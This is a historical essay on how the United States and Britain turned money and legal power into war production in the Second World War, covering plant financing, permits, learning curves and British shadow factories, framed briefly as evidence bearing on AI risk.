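# Wartime Industrial Mobilization as Evidence on How Fast Money and State Power Become Physical Capacity

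## How war production was run and how its speed can be measured

Industrial mobilization means shifting a country's factories, materials and workers from civilian to war production. The United States and Britain mobilized on a very large scale in the Second World War. Their governments ordered ships, aircraft and tanks, paid for many of the plants that made them, and took legal power to decide who got steel and what car factories built. Gropman (1996), in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*, puts American tank output at 309 in 1940 and 29,500 in 1943.

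These programs offer evidence on how long shortages, permits and a lack of workers hold back a buyer with ample money and legal power. From the middle of 1940, a lack of money seldom held back American war production. In the second half of that year, Congress appropriated $10.5 billion for munitions contracts, nine times what the Army and Navy together had spent in fiscal year 1937. Yet Donald Nelson, the Sears executive who later ran US war production, wrote that the hardest lesson of 1941 was that "a lot of money was not enough". This matters for AI risk because the faster money becomes working capacity, the less shortages, permits and a lack of workers restrain any well-funded company or government that wants to build more powerful systems.

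Conversion friction is anything that makes turning money into working physical capacity slower or more expensive, such as a material shortage, a missing permit or a lack of workers. At a given moment, one scarce input, called the binding limit, usually limits output, and adding more of anything else does not increase it. Gropman gives the example of a planner who allots steel for aircraft engines when there is too little aluminum for the airframes.

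The main limit on American war production changed during the war. In 1941, the industrialists who surveyed plants for the government found that the worst shortage was of machine tools, the machines that cut and shape metal parts. The main problem was raw materials in 1942 and a shortage of workers by 1944. Early on, the country had slack, meaning idle workers, plants and materials it could use without reducing other production. Gropman counts 8.1 million unemployed Americans in 1940 and 670,000 in 1944, though economists dispute how much slack was left by Pearl Harbor.

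### The agencies and their powers

Britain began to rearm several years before the United States, and by 1943 about 45 percent of its working population was in the armed forces or war-related industry, compared with 35 percent in the United States.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-1930s | Britain begins to rearm |
| August 1939 | The US government forms the War Resources Board to study mobilization |
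| September 1939 | Germany invades Poland and war begins in Europe |
| May 1940 | Germany attacks France; President Roosevelt revives the National Defense Advisory Commission, seven advisers with no chairman and no power to decide |
| January 1941 | Roosevelt creates the Office of Production Management |
| March 1941 | The Lend-Lease Act lets the United States supply allies without payment |
| August 1941 | Roosevelt adds the Supply Priorities and Allocations Board |
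| December 1941 | Japan attacks Pearl Harbor and the United States enters the war |
| January 1942 | The War Production Board (WPB) takes over control of materials and production |
| November 1942 | The WPB announces the Controlled Materials Plan, which allots steel, copper and aluminum by quantity |
| May 1943 | Roosevelt creates the Office of War Mobilization to settle disputes between agencies |
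| November 1943 | US war production peaks |
| August 1945 | Japan surrenders; the WPB closes in November |

The list includes so many American agencies because Roosevelt kept creating bodies without giving them the final say. The Office of Production Management could only advise him on priorities, and its divisions sent businessmen who needed a decision back and forth, sometimes for weeks. The WPB had much wider powers on paper, but its chairman, Nelson, left military purchasing to the Army and Navy, and agencies that lost an argument with him could still appeal to the president. Those appeals largely stopped with the Office of War Mobilization, whose director, James Byrnes, had Roosevelt's explicit backing. That office was created 45 months after the first study board. Legal power existed well before anyone could use it to make a final decision, and this delay was itself a conversion friction.

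Gropman concludes that the United States could have made more munitions sooner. The economic historian Alexander Field, in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (2025), finds it hard to see how the country could have moved faster in 1942 and 1943. The two judgments conflict less than they seem to, because much of Gropman's complaint concerns the two years before Pearl Harbor.

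The early agencies' main tool was the priority rating, a government-issued rank that determined which orders a manufacturer had to fill first. If a mill had two one-ton orders for copper but only one ton to sell, it had to fill the higher-ranked order, even if the other buyer was an older customer or offered more money. In March 1941 the Office of Production Management required aluminum producers to put defense orders ahead of civilian ones, and controls on copper, steel, rubber and other materials followed. A rating set an order's place in line but did not guarantee that there would be enough metal left to fill it, and by 1942 officials had issued so many top ratings that the system broke down.

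### How much came after Pearl Harbor

Government purchases rose from about a sixth of the American economy in 1939 to well over two-fifths in 1945, a larger share than ever before. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic product* puts them at 16.2 percent of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year) in 1939, and Ilzetzki (2023), in *Learning by Necessity*, puts them at 44 percent in 1945. Ilzetzki's figure of 9 percent for the war's onset looks too low; it is close to the Bureau's figure for 1929, 9.2 percent. These totals include everything state and local governments bought, such as schools and roads. Federal purchases alone were 6.7 percent of GDP in 1939, according to the Bureau. Gropman puts war outlays alone at less than 2 percent of national output in 1939 and 40 percent in 1944.

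Field argues, contrary to a common belief, that the American economy was not close to fully mobilized when Japan attacked in December 1941. By then the country had done barely 5 percent of the real (price-adjusted) defense spending it would do between 1940 and the end of the war. Its factories had completed only 1 in 12 of the more than 300,000 aircraft they would build, and these were not the largest or most expensive ones. Gropman's aircraft counts, which start in January 1940, imply a slightly higher share, about 9.5 percent. The armed forces had grown from 330,000 people in 1939 to 1.6 million in 1941, and would later exceed 12 million. Apart from machine tools, there was little or no rationing for consumers or producers.

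The annual growth rates follow the same pattern. Real government purchases rose 68 percent in 1941, 132 percent in 1942, 50 percent in 1943 and 12 percent in 1944, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Real Government Consumption Expenditures and Gross Investment*.

The 5 percent figure understates how much had happened before the attack. Gropman reports about $2 billion of factory construction in 1940, more than $4 billion in 1941 and almost $8.5 billion in 1942, so about two-fifths of the three-year total came before 1942. Munitions output was also already climbing steeply during 1941. Factories must be built before they can produce anything, so a country can be well into a buildup when it has finished few aircraft. The surge in output in 1942 and 1943 depended a good deal on factories paid for earlier.

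### Three dates for each program

The measured speed of the mobilization therefore depends on the starting date. In May 1940 Roosevelt called for the capacity to build 50,000 aircraft a year. American war production peaked in November 1943, 42 months after that call and 23 months after Pearl Harbor.

Programs can be compared using three dates: commitment, when the decision to fund the program is made; first output, when it delivers its first usable product; and peak output, the month of highest production. A speech does not count as commitment. After Roosevelt called for 50,000 aircraft, nobody told the Advisory Commission which types to build or how many of each, so manufacturers could hardly order tools.

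The causes of delay differ between the two intervals. Between commitment and first output, a program needs a design, a site, permission to build, a finished plant and machines to put in it. Between first output and the peak, the usual delays come from getting materials, training workers and fixing faults in the production process. A program can be quick in one interval and slow in the other. For example, one that converts an existing factory may skip most of the construction and then wait months for parts.

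Dating the first usable output still takes some judgment about what counts as usable. American aircraft plants built standardized models, as Ilzetzki describes, and the Army or Navy then altered them at separate modification centers to suit its own needs. An aircraft counted as delivered when it left the factory might not yet have been ready for its squadron.

Peak output has a different weakness, because production can fall when the buyer wants less. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer 2020) traces production of the M-20, a Ford armored car, from its start in May 1943 to a peak of 400 a month that September. By the spring of 1944 output had dropped sharply, although the hours of labor per car kept falling. War orders as a whole declined in 1944. A program's peak month may therefore understate how much it could have produced.

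### What a fast program can hide

A short interval between commitment and peak shows only speed, because the extra output may have replaced other goods, as much American war production did. Gropman compares the 45 percent rise in total industrial output from 1941 to 1944 with the 38 percent rise in the peacetime years from 1921 to 1924. The difference is far too small to explain why tank production grew almost a hundredfold between 1940 and 1943. He attributes that growth to government-funded construction and the conversion of existing industry. Automakers built their last civilian car of the war on February 10, 1942, and went on to make about a fifth of the country's war output. Tank production therefore shows fairly well how fast a government could redirect the economy, but it is a poor guide to how fast the whole economy could grow.

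Cost is also easy to overlook. Lafond and colleagues report that in 1940 there were twelve official criteria for placing a contract, including speed of delivery, quality and price. The WPB's statement of March 1942 left out price and listed only three criteria. Speed came first, followed by saving the best facilities for the most difficult work and choosing firms that needed the least new machinery. Most aircraft contracts were also cost-plus-fixed-fee, which meant the government repaid a firm's audited costs and added a fee agreed in advance. The firm therefore gained little directly by spending less, though it could hope that good performance would bring more orders.

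The list also no longer included quality. A monthly count gives sound and defective products the same weight, so it overstates what a plant achieved if the plant met its schedule by passing work that later needed repair. The omission of quality does not prove that wartime goods were worse, and officers who had to fight with the equipment had their own reasons to reject bad work.

### Learning curves and total factor productivity

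Output can also rise because workers and managers get better at the job. In 1936 Theodore Wright, who later headed US aircraft production, proposed that the cost of making a given airplane at a given plant falls in a regular way as the total number built grows. This is the learning curve. Written for labor hours, it is

hours for unit n = hours for unit 1 × n^(−b)

where n is the unit's place in the sequence and b sets how steeply the hours fall. Take an invented aircraft whose first unit needs 1,000 hours, with b equal to 0.322. Each doubling of the total then cuts the hours by about 20 percent. The second unit takes 800 hours, the fourth 640, the eighth 512 and the hundredth about 227. A workforce that supplies 10,000 hours a month could build ten aircraft a month at the first unit's rate and about 44 at the hundredth's, without hiring anyone.

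Hours per aircraft fall fastest early in production. Cutting them from 1,000 to 800 takes one more aircraft, while the same percentage cut after the hundredth aircraft takes another hundred. The formula starts at unit 1, so it doesn't cover how long the plant took to finish that first aircraft.

A falling curve also does not establish that practice caused the fall. While a plant gains experience, it may also get new machines, or methods may improve throughout industry. These explanations are hard to separate in most industries because cumulative output and time rise together. The war broke that link because orders followed the needs of the battlefield, and production shot up, leveled off and then dropped. Lafond and colleagues used this to compare the two influences in data that included labor hours for 152 series of aircraft, ships and vehicles and unit costs for 523 munitions products.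 Experience and a general trend over time each accounted for roughly half of the decline in costs. The effect of experience varied greatly between products, so it is risky to apply a b estimated for one product to another.

Labor hours are only part of what a factory uses. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to labor and capital (buildings and equipment) combined. Field calculates TFP growth by subtracting the growth of these inputs from the growth of output, giving labor a weight of 0.7 and capital 0.3. Suppose that in one year output rises 10 percent, labor 8 percent and capital 20 percent. Combined inputs have grown by 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 20, or 11.6 percent, so TFP has fallen by 1.6 percent even though output has risen.

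Learning curves and TFP can move in opposite directions, as Field shows with two heavy bombers. A country builds B-24s at falling cost, then stops, retools and starts on the B-29, which is far more expensive at first but also becomes cheaper. Costs fall within each production run, but whether bomber-making as a whole became more productive depends on how many B-24s one B-29 is worth. The B-29 cost about three times as much on average, so unless it was worth at least three B-24s, a bomber of given quality had become more expensive. It flew farther, carried more and had a pressurized cabin, but there was no market price to show what these improvements were worth, because the government was the only customer. Field finds that productivity in American manufacturing fell during the war, a conclusion that some economists still reject.

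## Government money, land and legal permission for new plants

In June 1940 the U.S. Congress appropriated $400 million for 4,000 planes. Seven weeks later the Secretary of War testified that the government had signed contracts for only 33. In *Policies Governing Private Financing of Emergency Facilities*, a history written inside the War Production Board, Allen (1944) attributes the delay to two problems: officials had not decided how far the civilian economy should give way to defense, and nobody had yet settled manufacturers' fears about new plants.

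### Why firms held back

Investors mainly feared being left with a useless factory, because a plant might last for decades but the orders that justified it could stop within a year or two. They remembered Hog Island, a First World War shipyard that was useless by 1923. Time's *War Front State of Rearmament* asked why stockholders of the carmaker Packard should risk $30 million on aircraft-engine equipment when peace might destroy the market.

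Tax rules made the risk worse. Each year, a firm could normally deduct from its taxable income about 5 percent of the cost of a building and 10 percent of the cost of equipment. If it abandoned the plant early, it could deduct the rest as a loss, but only in that year, when it might have little profit to tax. The Vinson-Trammell Act, passed in 1934 out of anger at First World War profiteering, also capped profits on military aircraft and naval ships.

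Cheap credit did not overcome these objections. In mid-June 1940 William Knudsen, a former General Motors executive on the Advisory Commission, asked the Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC) to pay for an aircraft engine plant near Cincinnati. The RFC was a government bank founded in 1932 to lend during the Depression. American Affairs' *When the Government Owned Factories* sets out the terms offered to Curtiss-Wright, the country's largest aircraft manufacturer. The RFC would lend the full cost of the plant at 3 percent interest, plus $22 million of interest-free working capital. Curtiss-Wright would repay the plant loan only from sales, at $800 an engine, and would keep the plant after the war.

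Curtiss-Wright refused. A postwar Army study attributed this to fear that orders would stop before the plant had paid for itself. That cannot be the whole explanation, because under Knudsen's plan the government would forgive any part of the loan left unpaid when orders were canceled. The profit cap probably mattered as much. It limited Curtiss-Wright's profit to 8 percent of the contract price, and the $800 would have made the profit on each engine look larger than it was.

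### Tax relief and guaranteed repayment

Lawyers for the Advisory Commission proposed a faster tax write-off on July 3, 1940, and the White House backed it a week later. Roosevelt wanted Congress to pass it together with a new tax on excess profits, so it did not become law until October 8. The wait delayed some production. Edward Stettinius, the commissioner for industrial materials, told his colleagues in July that makers of light armor plate would not begin work until they knew the rate.

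The new law let a firm deduct the whole cost of an approved defense plant over five years, or faster if the emergency ended sooner. It also suspended the Vinson-Trammell profit limits. For example, the owner of a hypothetical $10 million factory building, taxed at 50 percent of profits, would normally deduct 5 percent of the building's cost, or $500,000, each year and save $250,000 in tax. The five-year rule raised the yearly deduction to $2 million and the saving to $1 million. After five years, the owner would have recovered $5 million through lower taxes instead of $1.25 million, but would still have to earn the other $5 million from sales. Hans Klagsbrunn, an RFC lawyer, wrote that the tax benefit shortened the period of risk without eliminating it.

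Getting approval was slow. A firm needed a certificate of necessity from both the Advisory Commission and the War or Navy Department. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amending Section 124 of Internal Revenue Code by Extending Time for Certification* (1941) explains that a firm at first had to obtain this certificate before starting construction, though certificates granted before February 5, 1941, were exempt from this rule. The firm also needed a second certificate stating either that the government was not already paying for the plant through higher prices or that the contract protected the government's stake in it.

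The agencies argued over procedure and did not publish application forms until November 1. Few firms applied until the deadline approached, and then so many applied that Congress had to extend it. By May 17, 1941, according to Allen, firms had filed 1,421 applications for the certificate of non-reimbursement, covering 20,441 contracts. Officials had rejected 15 on their merits, and firms had withdrawn 49. The chairman of the Senate Finance Committee said this certificate had caused the greatest difficulty. In October 1941, Congress took the Advisory Commission out of the process and gave firms six months from the start of construction to apply. In February 1942, it repealed the certificate of non-reimbursement, sixteen months after creating it.

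Firms eventually used the write-off for about $6.5 billion of facilities, roughly a quarter of manufacturing investment in the period. Most of the projects were small, and the War Department's certificates covered less than $300,000 each on average, so the tax break seems to have worked better for extensions and new machines than for very large plants.

The Commission had also tried to involve banks through the Emergency Plant Facilities contract, announced in August 1940. A firm borrowed privately to build a plant, and the government repaid the cost in sixty monthly installments. A separate law let the firm pledge those payments to its bank. A Federal Reserve survey found that lenders had about $3 billion available for defense plants. But repayment could begin only after the firm had finished building and obtained a government certificate. The government also had to keep enough cash on hand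 to pay off the full balance, so it paid interest on debts it could have settled at once. Firms largely dropped the contract when the RFC offered something simpler.

### The Defense Plant Corporation

The simpler arrangement was for the government to own the plant. Clifford Durr, the RFC's general counsel, argued that if the government put up most of the money, it should keep title to the factories and let experienced manufacturers run them. Congress gave the RFC the powers to do this on June 25, 1940, over the objection of Senator Robert Taft, who thought they would let the government enter almost any business. The RFC set up the Defense Plant Corporation (DPC) on August 22.

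A project began with a sponsor, usually the War Department, which decided what it needed and which firm should make it. The Defense Plant Corporation drew up a contract and paid for construction and machinery. It owned the finished plant and leased it to the firm, at first for $1 a year if the firm was producing for the government. The firm hired the workers and managed production. When the emergency ended, the War or Navy Department could keep the plant. If it chose not to, the firm could buy the plant at cost less depreciation or negotiate a price. If the firm also declined, the plant stayed with the government. The firm therefore bore the risk of running the plant badly, while the government bore the risk that the plant would lose its value in peacetime.

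The DPC also helped sponsors build before Congress had voted all the money. In about 70 percent of cases, the sponsor paid a fixed share of the cost immediately and promised the rest if Congress later provided it (Henderson 1946, *Construction Activities of the Reconstruction Finance Corporation*). Sponsors still owed about $2 billion under these promises at the end of 1945.

The DPC aimed to act on every sponsor's request within 24 hours. The journalist Eliot Janeway described a routine in which the War Department telephoned its applications in the morning, lawyers finished the contracts by evening and the company had its money the next day. The 24 hours started only when the sponsor made its recommendation, so they exclude the time the sponsor spent choosing a product, a site and a manufacturer.

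Large deals took much longer once Jesse Jones, who controlled the RFC, began to negotiate them himself in 1941. That June the DPC's staff had terms ready with Reynolds Metals for new aluminum capacity. Jones stopped them and negotiated instead with Alcoa, until then the only American producer of raw aluminum. The resulting contract favored Alcoa so heavily that Durr thought it probably broke antitrust law, and the controversy took up months. American Affairs blames Jones's delays for leaving less than a tenth of the new capacity available when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. Some of that shortfall was unavoidable, since even a contract signed in June would have left only six months to build smelters.

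According to quarterly figures from Henderson, then the RFC's chairman, the RFC and its subsidiaries authorized $290 million for war facilities in the last quarter of 1940, $186 million in the first quarter of 1941 and $679 million in the third. Authorizations jumped after Pearl Harbor, but they had already grown during 1941, so Jones may have slowed important projects without stopping the program's growth.

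| Period | RFC authorizations for war facilities |
|---|---|
| July–December 1940 | $0.32 billion |
| 1941 | $1.78 billion |
| January–March 1942 | $2.60 billion |
| April–June 1942 | $1.62 billion |
| July–December 1942 | $0.93 billion |

By the end of 1945, the Defense Plant Corporation alone had authorized $8.97 billion, including $3.2 billion for aircraft, engines and parts. These authorizations were upper limits on spending. The Reconstruction Finance Corporation's investment in the defense plant program was $6.76 billion in June 1945.

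One of the DPC's most effective measures, ordering machine tools in advance, cost it almost nothing. Toolmakers already had up to eighteen months of orders waiting, but they hesitated to expand because the War Department had abruptly canceled their contracts at the end of the First World War. From December 1940 the DPC ordered tools before anyone knew which factory would need them, and paid 30 percent up front. When a manufacturer bought a tool, the DPC's obligation ended. The RFC committed about $1.9 billion in this way and, according to Henderson, had less than $3 million tied up in tools it was required to take. The cost stayed low because manufacturers bought the tools. If the war had ended in 1942, the government would have been left with a large number of them.

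The speed had other drawbacks. Postwar auditors criticized the DPC for "excessive disregard of cost" and found that it had no reliable figure for what it had invested in each plant. The DPC had let sponsors choose the projects, and they had less reason to economize because they often paid only part of the bill.

### How much of the capital the government owned

The federal government paid for most of the expansion in some industries. *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the service's official history, says the government paid almost 90 percent of the cost of expanding and converting plants for aircraft. For manufacturing as a whole, Field estimates that government-owned plant equaled about 8 percent of private capital in 1941, 27 percent in 1942, 41 percent in 1943 and 50 percent in 1944, or about a third of the combined total by that last year.

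To get these percentages, Field took an earlier estimate of government investment in manufacturing, subtracted plant that had gone out of use, and compared the result with private capital valued at the same 1958 prices. Because this method measures plants by their inflation-adjusted cost, it can't show whether a hurriedly built shell factory was as useful as an ordinary factory of the same price. Much of the wartime equipment had little use after the war. By 1948 the government's addition to private capital had fallen to 32 percent.

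### Paying firms to produce

When the government provided a factory for free, it still had to decide how much to pay the firm that ran it. Nobody could reliably estimate the cost of a new bomber before building one, so a fixed price would have left the manufacturer with the risk of a wrong estimate. During the First World War, the government had often paid a firm's costs plus a percentage of those costs, which rewarded waste. Congress later outlawed such contracts, as *Acquisition in World War II* recounts.

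The cost-plus-fixed-fee contract removed the contractor's reward for higher costs. Suppose the two sides expect an order to cost $100 million and agree on a fee of $6 million. If it costs $120 million, the government repays the extra $20 million but the fee stays at $6 million. Under the older contracts, which set the fee as a percentage of actual cost, a 6 percent fee would have risen to $7.2 million. A law of July 2, 1940 let the Army negotiate fixed-fee contracts and limited the fee to 7 percent of estimated cost.

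Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, wrote that in a capitalist country preparing for war, "you've got to let business make money out of the process" (quoted in Gropman).

### The power to compel

Besides offering generous terms, the government could also control production. Congress began the wartime system of controls with an act of June 28, 1940, and widened it several times.

| Law | Main powers over production and plants |
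|---|---|
| Selective Training and Service Act, September 1940 | The president could place compulsory orders with a firm and take over its plant if it refused |
| First War Powers Act, December 1941 | Agencies could sign and amend contracts without the usual rules, including competitive bidding, and pay in advance |
| Second War Powers Act, March 1942 | The government could allocate materials, punish violations as crimes, and take possession of condemned land as soon as it filed in court |
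| Small Business Mobilization Act, June 1942 | The WPB's chairman could protect firms from antitrust prosecution by certifying that their cooperation was necessary for the war |

The government had the legal power to compel companies throughout 1941, which probably strengthened its bargaining position. Officials still spent months negotiating with Alcoa and Bethlehem Steel because they needed the firms' engineers and managers. If they had seized a company, they would not have known how to run a smelter. Durr resigned in October 1941 over such deals, warning that it would be fatal for the government to concede that it was weaker than its corporations.

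### Permits, lawsuits and the power to refuse

In 1941, a large private plant needed a local building permit and, in many towns, had to comply with zoning rules. A dock or water intake on a navigable river required approval from the Army Corps of Engineers, and a private hydroelectric dam could need a federal license. Defense agencies also influenced the choice of site. Under the War Department's rules of October 1940, a contractor could choose Defense Plant Corporation (DPC) money for a complete new plant only if it was at an "approved strategic location".

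Several of the longest reviews a comparable project may face today did not exist during the war, so the government did not need emergency powers to override them. Congress created the federal historic-preservation review in 1966 and began requiring environmental impact studies in 1970. Federal air and water permits for large industrial plants and the Endangered Species Act date from the 1970s.

People objected to new plants but had little legal means of stopping them. Under an act of 1931, the government could take title to land by filing a declaration in court and depositing its estimate of the land's value. The owner could dispute the price later. In 1940 the War Department agreed to buy farms at Weldon Spring, Missouri, for an explosives plant, then decided the prices were too high and condemned the land instead. The owners won in the Supreme Court in *Muschany v. United States* in February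 1945, when the plant had already been making explosives for years. Landowners at the atomic bomb sites of Hanford and Oak Ridge also had to leave before settling what the government owed them. Local resistance had more effect on housing, notably around Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run, where officials fought a federal plan for a workers' town.

The firmest refusals came from the mobilization agencies. In October 1941 the Supply Priorities and Allocations Board announced that it would deny scarce materials to nonessential construction. The WPB went further in April 1942, barring most nonmilitary construction above small cost limits without its permission. It could also hold up a war plant by withholding the priority ratings needed for steel and machinery. In March 1942 two officers had warned the Army and Navy's munitions board that the country was on course to have plants idle for lack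 of equipment or raw materials.

Permission to build thus became a real limit in 1942, but largely because materials had run short. Approving every plant would not have produced more steel and would have left more plants half finished. RFC authorizations fell by 85 percent between the first and last quarters of 1942, partly because of refusals but also because the military had by then ordered most of the plants it wanted. According to the Army Air Forces' history, the work of providing capacity for aircraft production was almost complete before the country had been at war for a year.

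## British aircraft factories and the direction of labor

By the time the United States set up the Defense Plant Corporation in August 1940, the British government had spent four years building war factories, known as shadow factories, for private firms to run. The state paid for the buildings and machinery, and a car maker or another outside firm usually managed production for a fee. The first factories took about two years to produce anything. By 1942 Britain had most of the aircraft plant it needed, and the supply of workers was becoming the main limit on output.

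### The first shadow factories

Ritchie, in *British Military Aircraft Production, 1935-41*, traces the proposal to bring in car makers to a budget change. Late in 1935 the Air Ministry, which ran the Royal Air Force (RAF) and bought its aircraft, was drawing up a rearmament program called Scheme F, and its officials thought the existing aircraft firms could do the work. The Chief of the Air Staff then pointed out that much of the spending would fall after March 1939, the deadline for completing the force, so officials moved £12 million into earlier years without working out what factories could build. The new budget implied close to 4,000 aircraft in 1937, when the ministry had been hoping, rather optimistically, for 3,000. Christopher Bullock, the ministry's senior civil servant, thought the existing firms were most unlikely to reach the higher figure and proposed using the car makers as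 well.

Austin and Rootes agreed to build complete light bombers, the Battle and the Blenheim. Five car companies also joined the Bristol Aeroplane Company in making its Mercury engine. The ministry wanted each firm to make half an engine so that each would learn enough to build whole ones in wartime. The firms preferred to make one group of parts each. Standard, for instance, would make the cylinders, and Rover the pistons and connecting rods. This avoided duplicating tools and jigs (the frames that hold parts in position), and the ministry agreed because of the 1939 deadline.

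The drawback was that the slowest firm set the pace for the rest. By February 1937 Humber, which made the engine's blower, had received from Bristol only 210 of the 3,000 drawings of jigs and tools it needed. It then had technical trouble with the blower, and by December its delays threatened the whole group's output. The ministry also caused delay. It had authorized 2,000 engines, including spares, in November 1936, but early in 1938 it still had not decided whether it wanted more. The official in charge quietly advised managers to slow down to the speed of the slowest firm so that they would not run out of work. The ministry ordered another 2,000 engines that spring, after Germany annexed Austria.

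Including sets of spares, the group had delivered 72 engines by June 1938, 218 by September and 3,147 by the following June. The bomber factories also began production in 1938, about two years after the commitment to build them. By then the Battle was obsolete and newer designs had overtaken the Blenheim. The ministry had chosen both because firms new to aircraft needed finished drawings from the start, but the designs aged while the factories were being built. In later schemes, it assigned factories to aircraft and engines still under development, accepting the risk that some would fail.

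Once the engine group was running, its costs fell quickly. Its first 500 Mercury engines averaged £1,915 each, the next 500 averaged £1,306, and the batch after that averaged £1,197. Bristol's own engines cost just under £1,500. This looks like a learning curve, although larger orders also let the firms lay out their production lines more efficiently.

### Castle Bromwich

In 1938 the government set a much larger goal, the capacity to build 2,000 aircraft a month by the end of 1941. One of the new plants, at Castle Bromwich near Birmingham, was to make up to 240 Spitfire fighters a month. Lord Nuffield, the head of Morris Motors, agreed to manage it. *Nuffield to "Spitfire"*, a British Paramount News newsreel from July 1938, put the plant's cost at £3 million.

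The air minister, Kingsley Wood, gave Parliament the planned dates that November (Hansard, 1938). One member complained that builders had taken four months to start on the steelwork. Wood replied that there had been a great deal of preliminary work and that Nuffield had moved fast.

| Date | Castle Bromwich |
|---|---|
| May 23, 1938 | The government authorizes the factory |
| July 15, 1938 | Drainage and excavation begin |
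| February 1939 | Wood's date for starting to use part of the factory |
| August 1939 | Wood's date for finishing the whole factory |
| May 20, 1940 | The government tells Vickers-Armstrongs to take over from Nuffield |
| June 1940 | The first ten Spitfires |
| October–December 1940 | An average of 76 Spitfires a month |

First output thus came 25 months after commitment and 10 months after the date set for finishing the building. Ritchie reports that managers from Vickers-Armstrongs, whose subsidiary Supermarine had designed the Spitfire, found that Nuffield's staff had still not finished the tooling. They also found that many parts needed precision machining for which the factory had neither the machines nor the workers. The system for moving work through the machine department had collapsed, and there were too few jigs for assembling wings. Vickers ordered 24 more wing jigs, lent experienced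 staff from its other plants and brought in the equipment maker Joseph Lucas to reorganize the machine department, which was working efficiently by July.

Accounts differ on who was to blame. The Birmingham Civic Society faults Nuffield's team for trying to build Spitfires like cars. Warwickshire Industrial Archaeology Society's *Wartime Shadow Factory System* puts more weight on the stream of design changes Supermarine sent to the factory. The two explanations are compatible, because a car maker saves labor with special tools for a fixed design, and a changed design can make those tools useless. Herbert Austin had seen this danger in the engine scheme in 1936, and his group had mostly bought general-purpose machines.

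Workers also repeatedly stopped work over pay, according to a private memoir quoted by McKinstry, a historian of the Spitfire. The memoir's author suspected political sabotage too, but that was one man's opinion. The aircraft manufacturer Richard Fairey investigated the plant in June 1940 and condemned Nuffield's management. Fairey was not neutral, because he thought his own factory should have been making Spitfires, according to a passage from McKinstry's book reproduced in *Fewer problems with UK aircraft production in the 1930s*, an online discussion.

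Vickers probably gets too much credit for the recovery. The Birmingham Civic Society counts 10 Spitfires in June, 23 in July, 37 in August and 56 in September. An aircraft normally took about six months from the making of its materials to delivery, so the first of these must have contained a good deal of work begun under Nuffield. Ritchie allows that the factory may already have overcome many of its early problems by May. (The Civic Society dates the transfer to March, but Ritchie's date of May 20 fits better with the change of government that caused it.)

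Castle Bromwich was not unusually slow for a new plant. The first shadow factories had needed about two years, and Ford's engine factory in Manchester, begun in 1939, delivered its first engines at the end of 1941. Nuffield's organization missed its promised dates badly, but those dates left very little time for tooling and training. A firm with suitable tools could move much faster. The aircraft maker A.V. Roe received a production order for the Lancaster bomber in November 1940 and delivered the first one just eleven months later, largely because the Lancaster could use many of the jigs and tools already ordered for the earlier Manchester bomber.

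Castle Bromwich became essential within months. German bombers hit Supermarine's main works at Southampton on September 26, 1940. Southampton's average monthly deliveries fell from 121 Spitfires in the third quarter to 59 in the fourth, while Castle Bromwich's rose from 39 to 76. *Castle Bromwich Aerodrome*, a local history, puts the factory's total output at 11,555 to 11,939 aircraft.

### What the emergency measures of 1940 achieved

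Winston Churchill became prime minister in May 1940, as Germany attacked France, and put the newspaper owner Lord Beaverbrook in charge of a new Ministry of Aircraft Production. The ministry concentrated on five types already in production, the Spitfire and Hurricane fighters and the Wellington, Whitley and Blenheim bombers. Until at least the end of September, materials, parts and workers could be taken from any other aircraft to build them. *From Dunkirk to Pearl Harbor*, Postan's chapter in the official history of British war production, reports that deliveries of new fighters rose from 256 in April to 467 in September. These deliveries more than covered the losses in the Battle of Britain, the RAF's defense against German air attacks that summer.

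Beaverbrook had no time to build factories. The Air Ministry had already started the plants that opened that summer, along with much of the expansion in metal supply. Output of aluminum-alloy sheet and strip rose from 2,200 tons in November 1939 to 4,850 tons in October 1940 as mills planned since 1938 came into use. Even the concentration on established aircraft types followed a proposal that Wilfrid Freeman, the Air Ministry's head of production, had made before the new ministry existed.

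The ministry could get aircraft out of the existing factories sooner. Firms now used the reserve of materials and half-finished work they had been building up to guard against stoppages. Day shifts in the main airframe factories averaged 63.6 hours a week in July. The ministry also moved machine tools to the factories making the five types, including 468 from the plants that were to build Bristol's new Hercules engine.

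Postan's monthly index of aircraft production gives a rough idea of how much this added. The index adjusts for the labor that different types of aircraft required and sets January 1942 at 1,000.

| Month | Index |
|---|---|
| January 1940 | 333 |
| March 1940 | 373 |
| May 1940 | 569 |
| June 1940 | 736 |
| August 1940 | 731 |
| September 1940 | 581 |
| January 1941 | 527 |
| February 1941 | 748 |

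Output rose 71 percent between January and May, and Beaverbrook was in office for only about the last two weeks of that period. It rose another 29 percent in June and stayed there through August. So nearly three-fifths of the rise from January to the June peak came before his measures could have had much effect. This comparison slightly overstates the Air Ministry's contribution, because bad weather, influenza and an order to make more spare parts had held deliveries down at the start of the year.

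The summer surge added slightly less than one month of production at May's rate. Output then fell back to about the May level until February. Bombing caused some of the fall, but workers were also exhausted and firms had used up their stocks. Most of the 1940 increase therefore seems to have come from factories and orders that predated Beaverbrook. His measures raised output by perhaps 30 percent for three months, partly by reducing it in the autumn. That may still have been well worth doing, since the fighters were needed most in August and September.

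During the Battle of Britain, factories built more aircraft partly by making fewer spare parts. In December 1939 the Air Ministry had told firms to devote 15 to 20 percent of output to spares, but during the battle spares averaged less than 6 percent of aircraft production. The factories had to make up for this later, and by February 1944, 18 percent of airframe workers were making spares.

Repairs were a more lasting success. Beaverbrook took over the Air Ministry's civilian repair organization, which had been working far below capacity, and enlarged it. Monthly repairs rose from an average of 177 aircraft in the second quarter of 1940 to 660 in the third. Repaired aircraft made up nearly 40 percent of the Spitfires and Hurricanes that reached the RAF in August and September. Repair also saved materials throughout the war. The metal used to repair 3,816 damaged Lancasters would have made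 only 622 new ones.

Other programs lost more. The British Army had left almost 700 tanks and 880 field guns in France, but Beaverbrook sent telegrams telling contractors to put aircraft first even if that meant setting aside other urgent work. Most slowed their other munitions orders. At the end of May the government gave anti-aircraft guns and small arms the same priority as aircraft and ranked tanks below them. In August the War Cabinet, the small group of ministers who directed the war, refused to raise tanks to the top rank. Makers of heavy bombers and new engines also had to wait, although Postan regards the disruption as temporary and notes that the ministry began restoring the suspended aircraft types within two months.

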